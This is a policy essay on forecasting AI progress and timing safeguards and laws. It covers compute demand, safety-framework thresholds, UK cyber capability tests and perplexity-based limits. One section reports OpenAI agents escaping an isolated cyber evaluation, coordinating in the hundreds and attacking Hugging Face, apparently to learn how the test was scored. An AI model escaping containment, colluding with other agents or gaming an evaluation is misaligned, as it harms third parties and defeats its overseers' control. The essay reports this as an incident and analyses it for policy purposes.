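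Anthropic's forecast for early 2026 was too low. *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports Amodei saying that the company had planned for tenfold growth but saw revenue and usage grow 80-fold in the first quarter. Despite the article's title, the 80-fold figure is an annualised rate, so demand roughly tripled in three months (80^(1/4) = 3.0). The plan implied growth of 1.8 times over the same period, so demand ended the quarter at about 1.7 times the planned level.

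That was enough to cause a shortage. In May, Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a data centre built by Elon Musk's competing AI company, and gained the use of 220,000 chips within a month. It then doubled the five-hour usage limits for its coding agent on most paid plans. Some customers had already said they were cancelling, though software bugs had also made the agent worse that spring.

The opposite risk appeared a few months later. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, equivalent to a fall from 36-fold to 4.4-fold annual growth. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi attributes the slowdown partly to users' dislike of several Claude Opus models at a time when GPT-6 Astra was impressive. A developer's need for capacity therefore depends on how its models compare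 with its rivals', which is harder to forecast than the progress of the whole industry.

Anthropic can't easily reduce the computing capacity it has ordered. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company has committed at least $475 billion to cloud providers, much of which it must pay however little its customers use. The total is about seven years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, but many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to thezvi, so it was in no immediate danger. It has also been offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments, which passes some of the forecasting risk to them.

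### Safety thresholds

Developers also have to prepare safeguards before they know when a model will need them. Their safety frameworks define levels of dangerous capability and the protection each level requires. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and needs safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability could open new routes to such harm, and needs safeguards during development as well.

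OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3 Codex. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra would be Critical, and on 1 September it confirmed that rating. This gave the company less than seven months to prepare for the stricter level. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that OpenAI gives GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating.

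The February rating was a precaution. Acting when a dangerous level of capability cannot be ruled out creates a safety margin, since proof may come only after release. But some restrictions will turn out to be unnecessary, and they can also hinder people who use the models to find and fix flaws.

Scheduled re-testing is meant to detect capability gains before they use up the safety margin. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a full assessment when a model had four times the effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better methods) of the last one assessed, or after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques. Testers also had to forecast informally whether results would improve before the next round.

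The margin has to cover both the wait until the next test and the time needed to prepare safeguards. If a dangerous capability corresponds to a certain length of task, then:

warning level = dangerous level / 2^((months between tests + months to prepare) / doubling time)

Suppose a developer tests its models every two months and needs three months to prepare safeguards. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every eight months, the developer should start preparing when a model reaches 65% of the length considered dangerous, or 48% if it doubles every 4.7 months. If the developer sets its warning level for the slower rate and progress follows the faster one, the safeguards could be two months late.

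Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, effective from 24 February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on Risk Reports and published roadmaps for safety work.

The argument for the change is that a company pausing alone would not stop its rivals and could leave less careful ones ahead. The objection is that the condition may rarely be met, because the median lead on the ECI lasts about seven weeks, which few people would call significant. Anthropic's share prospectus warned investors that the company's safety measures could slow its progress relative to rivals without similar constraints, and thezvi takes the prospectus to mean that the company will not slow down alone. Governments should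 therefore not base their plans on one developer pausing voluntarily.

### The UK's cyber forecasts

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) forecasts cyber capability from the length of the tasks that models complete. The UK technology department's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in December 2025, gave a doubling time of about eight months for some cyber tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute's internal estimate was 4.7 months by February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. Even without those two models, the shorter doubling time raises the one-year forecast for growth in task length from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold.

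AISI could not tell whether the two models had started a faster trend. Its tests were also becoming too easy. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that both models solved nearly all of the longest tasks, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, AISI could no longer have calculated a reliable time horizon.

AISI spent five months building a harder test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. At the rate AISI gave in February, the length of task that models can complete would more than double in five months. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra, on sale since September, solved it in all 11 attempts that ran to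 the end, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its attempts.

GPT-6 Astra scored only about six points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the ECI, so there was little in the scores to suggest such an abrupt change. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that AISI had been raising its forecasts throughout the year and that progress was still faster than it forecast.

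The result does not show that a model can break into a well-defended company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main reasons. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a mistake in the network gave the models more access than intended. The network was also much smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud services. But AISI considers the result a minimum, because a better harness, a larger budget or human help could improve it.

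Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, expects open-weight models to have this capability during 2027, according to Diario TI. That gives defenders a rough deadline, because nobody can enforce safeguards on every copy of an open-weight model.

### The attack on Hugging Face

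Capability tests measure what a model can do when someone gives it a task. OpenAI's agents acted without being asked when they broke out of their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the evaluation was scored.

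Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI didn't discover that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

OpenAI could have learned from a good forecast of cyber skill that its agents might be able to break into another company, but not whether they would try or whether hundreds of them would cooperate. Forecasts based on one agent's score also leave out what a large group can do together.

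The attack showed that safeguards designed for a model's release can come too late, because testing the model can itself cause harm. Developers need test environments that can hold a model that turns out stronger than forecast, and staff who can detect and stop an escape within hours.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that in October the UK proposed amending a cybersecurity bill so that organisations identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Serious incidents are rare, so near misses can reveal a trend sooner. The scheme's usefulness will depend on which organisations it covers and which models count as "frontier".

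### Acting on early or late evidence

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts and led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may impose measures that prove useless or harmful and are hard to remove, but if they wait for strong evidence, harm may occur before protections are in place.

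The dilemma is much milder when a measure is cheap and would be useful however AI develops. On 15 April, eight days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the UK minister Liz Kendall wrote to business leaders about the model. Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* reports that she told them to plan for a rapid increase in AI capabilities over the next year. She also advised boards to discuss cyber risks regularly and companies to rehearse their response to an attack. Companies would benefit from these steps even if AI stopped improving, so the government could recommend them without being sure of the trend.

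Early action can be very disruptive. In June, every customer lost access to Claude Fable 5 for 18 days because of US export controls based on evidence that Anthropic disputed. If the evidence had been right, though, waiting several months to confirm it could have done more harm. For a measure this disruptive, a short time limit with a required review reduces the harm if the measure proves mistaken.

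### Fixed dates and measured capability

Most AI laws take effect on fixed dates. The European Union had planned to apply most of its duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. New York's RAISE Act, which covers developers of frontier models, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois requires audits from 2028.

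A fixed date lets companies budget and hire in advance, and nobody has to agree on how capable a model is before the law applies. But the date does not move forward when AI progress speeds up, and lawmakers can also postpone it, as they did in Europe. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons would grow about 22-fold during the 16-month delay to the first group of duties. Such growth matters little for a duty to keep records, which is equally useful for weak and strong models, but it matters more for a rule that specifies particular tests or safeguards, because these may be obsolete before the rule applies.

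Lawmakers could instead tie duties to measured capability, as developers' own frameworks do. A law could require an outside audit once a model passes a named test of cyber skill. The requirement would take effect sooner if progress were fast and would not burden developers of weaker models.

But such a rule needs a test that stays hard enough as models improve, and AISI's cyber tasks became too easy within months. The scoring method can also determine whether a model crosses the threshold. METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol differed more than 20-fold depending on how it counted cheating, and a developer would have a strong incentive to use the lowest.

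Regulators also need access to the models. Infosecurity Magazine reports that AISI had only recently resumed testing frontier models in October, because the Trump administration had blocked testing by bodies outside the US. Britain could not have enforced a capability rule during the block, but a fixed date would still have applied.

A law can combine the two approaches by requiring registration, incident reports and audits from a fixed date, and adding stricter duties when a model reaches a threshold. Legislators would have to set the threshold below the dangerous level, for the same reason that developers need a margin. They would also have to let a technical body replace the test for that threshold when it saturates. Critics could reasonably object that this lets officials change the reach of a law without a vote, so the law should limit what they can change and require them to publish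 their reasons.

### Publishing progress in pretraining

Better public data would help with either kind of rule. AISI now publishes its report on AI trends regularly, but it revised its cyber estimate in February and did not publish the full analysis until May. Companies also hold data that governments cannot see.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed that developers publish a measure of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of data. Perplexity measures how well the model does this on data kept out of training, with lower values being better. Its logarithm is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next.

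OpenAI's figures come from its internal code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, with a loss of about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the later model.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measures, until they can monitor AI behaviour better. One possible milestone is developing a successor to current monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

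The measure has three advantages. Developers have tracked it for years, it does not depend on tasks that models soon master, and it still works if AI does much of the research. Ajeya Cotra considers it a natural basis for limits, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

A perplexity limit leaves out what developers do after pretraining. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores, although they are almost three years apart. The limit would therefore have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that period, including the arrival of reasoning models, the one clear jump on the ECI. A developer that reached the limit could keep making its models more capable through reinforcement learning.

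Comparing companies is also difficult, because they use different data and divide text into tokens differently. Microsoft avoided both problems by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data with the same tokens. It scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested reporting bits per byte instead:

bits per byte = log-perplexity / (ln 2 × average bytes per token)

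Suppose one model has a loss of 0.80 nats per token with tokens averaging four bytes, and another has a loss of 0.90 with tokens averaging five. That is 0.29 bits per byte for the first and 0.26 for the second, so the second predicts the text better despite its worse perplexity. Measuring in bits per byte corrects for the difference in token length, but developers would still need a shared set of test data that none of them had trained on.

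A limit also needs a reason for its level. Nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity, so choosing 0.70 would be a guess about danger. The proposal also does not specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, as IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes, citing Reuters. These gaps make the proposal a weak basis for a binding limit today, but they do not justify keeping the figures secret.

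A drawback of publication is that it shows rivals how far a company has got. thezvi also suggests that securities law may prevent Anthropic from releasing its figures until at least 14 December, when the quiet period after its share sale ends.

Forecasters would benefit even from figures that outsiders cannot compare between companies, because a series from one company can show a change of pace before its models reach the public. The perplexity of OpenAI's models fell much faster in 2026 than before. The company attributes this mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and to a lesser extent to automation. The researcher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the curve may be partly an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test data are limited.
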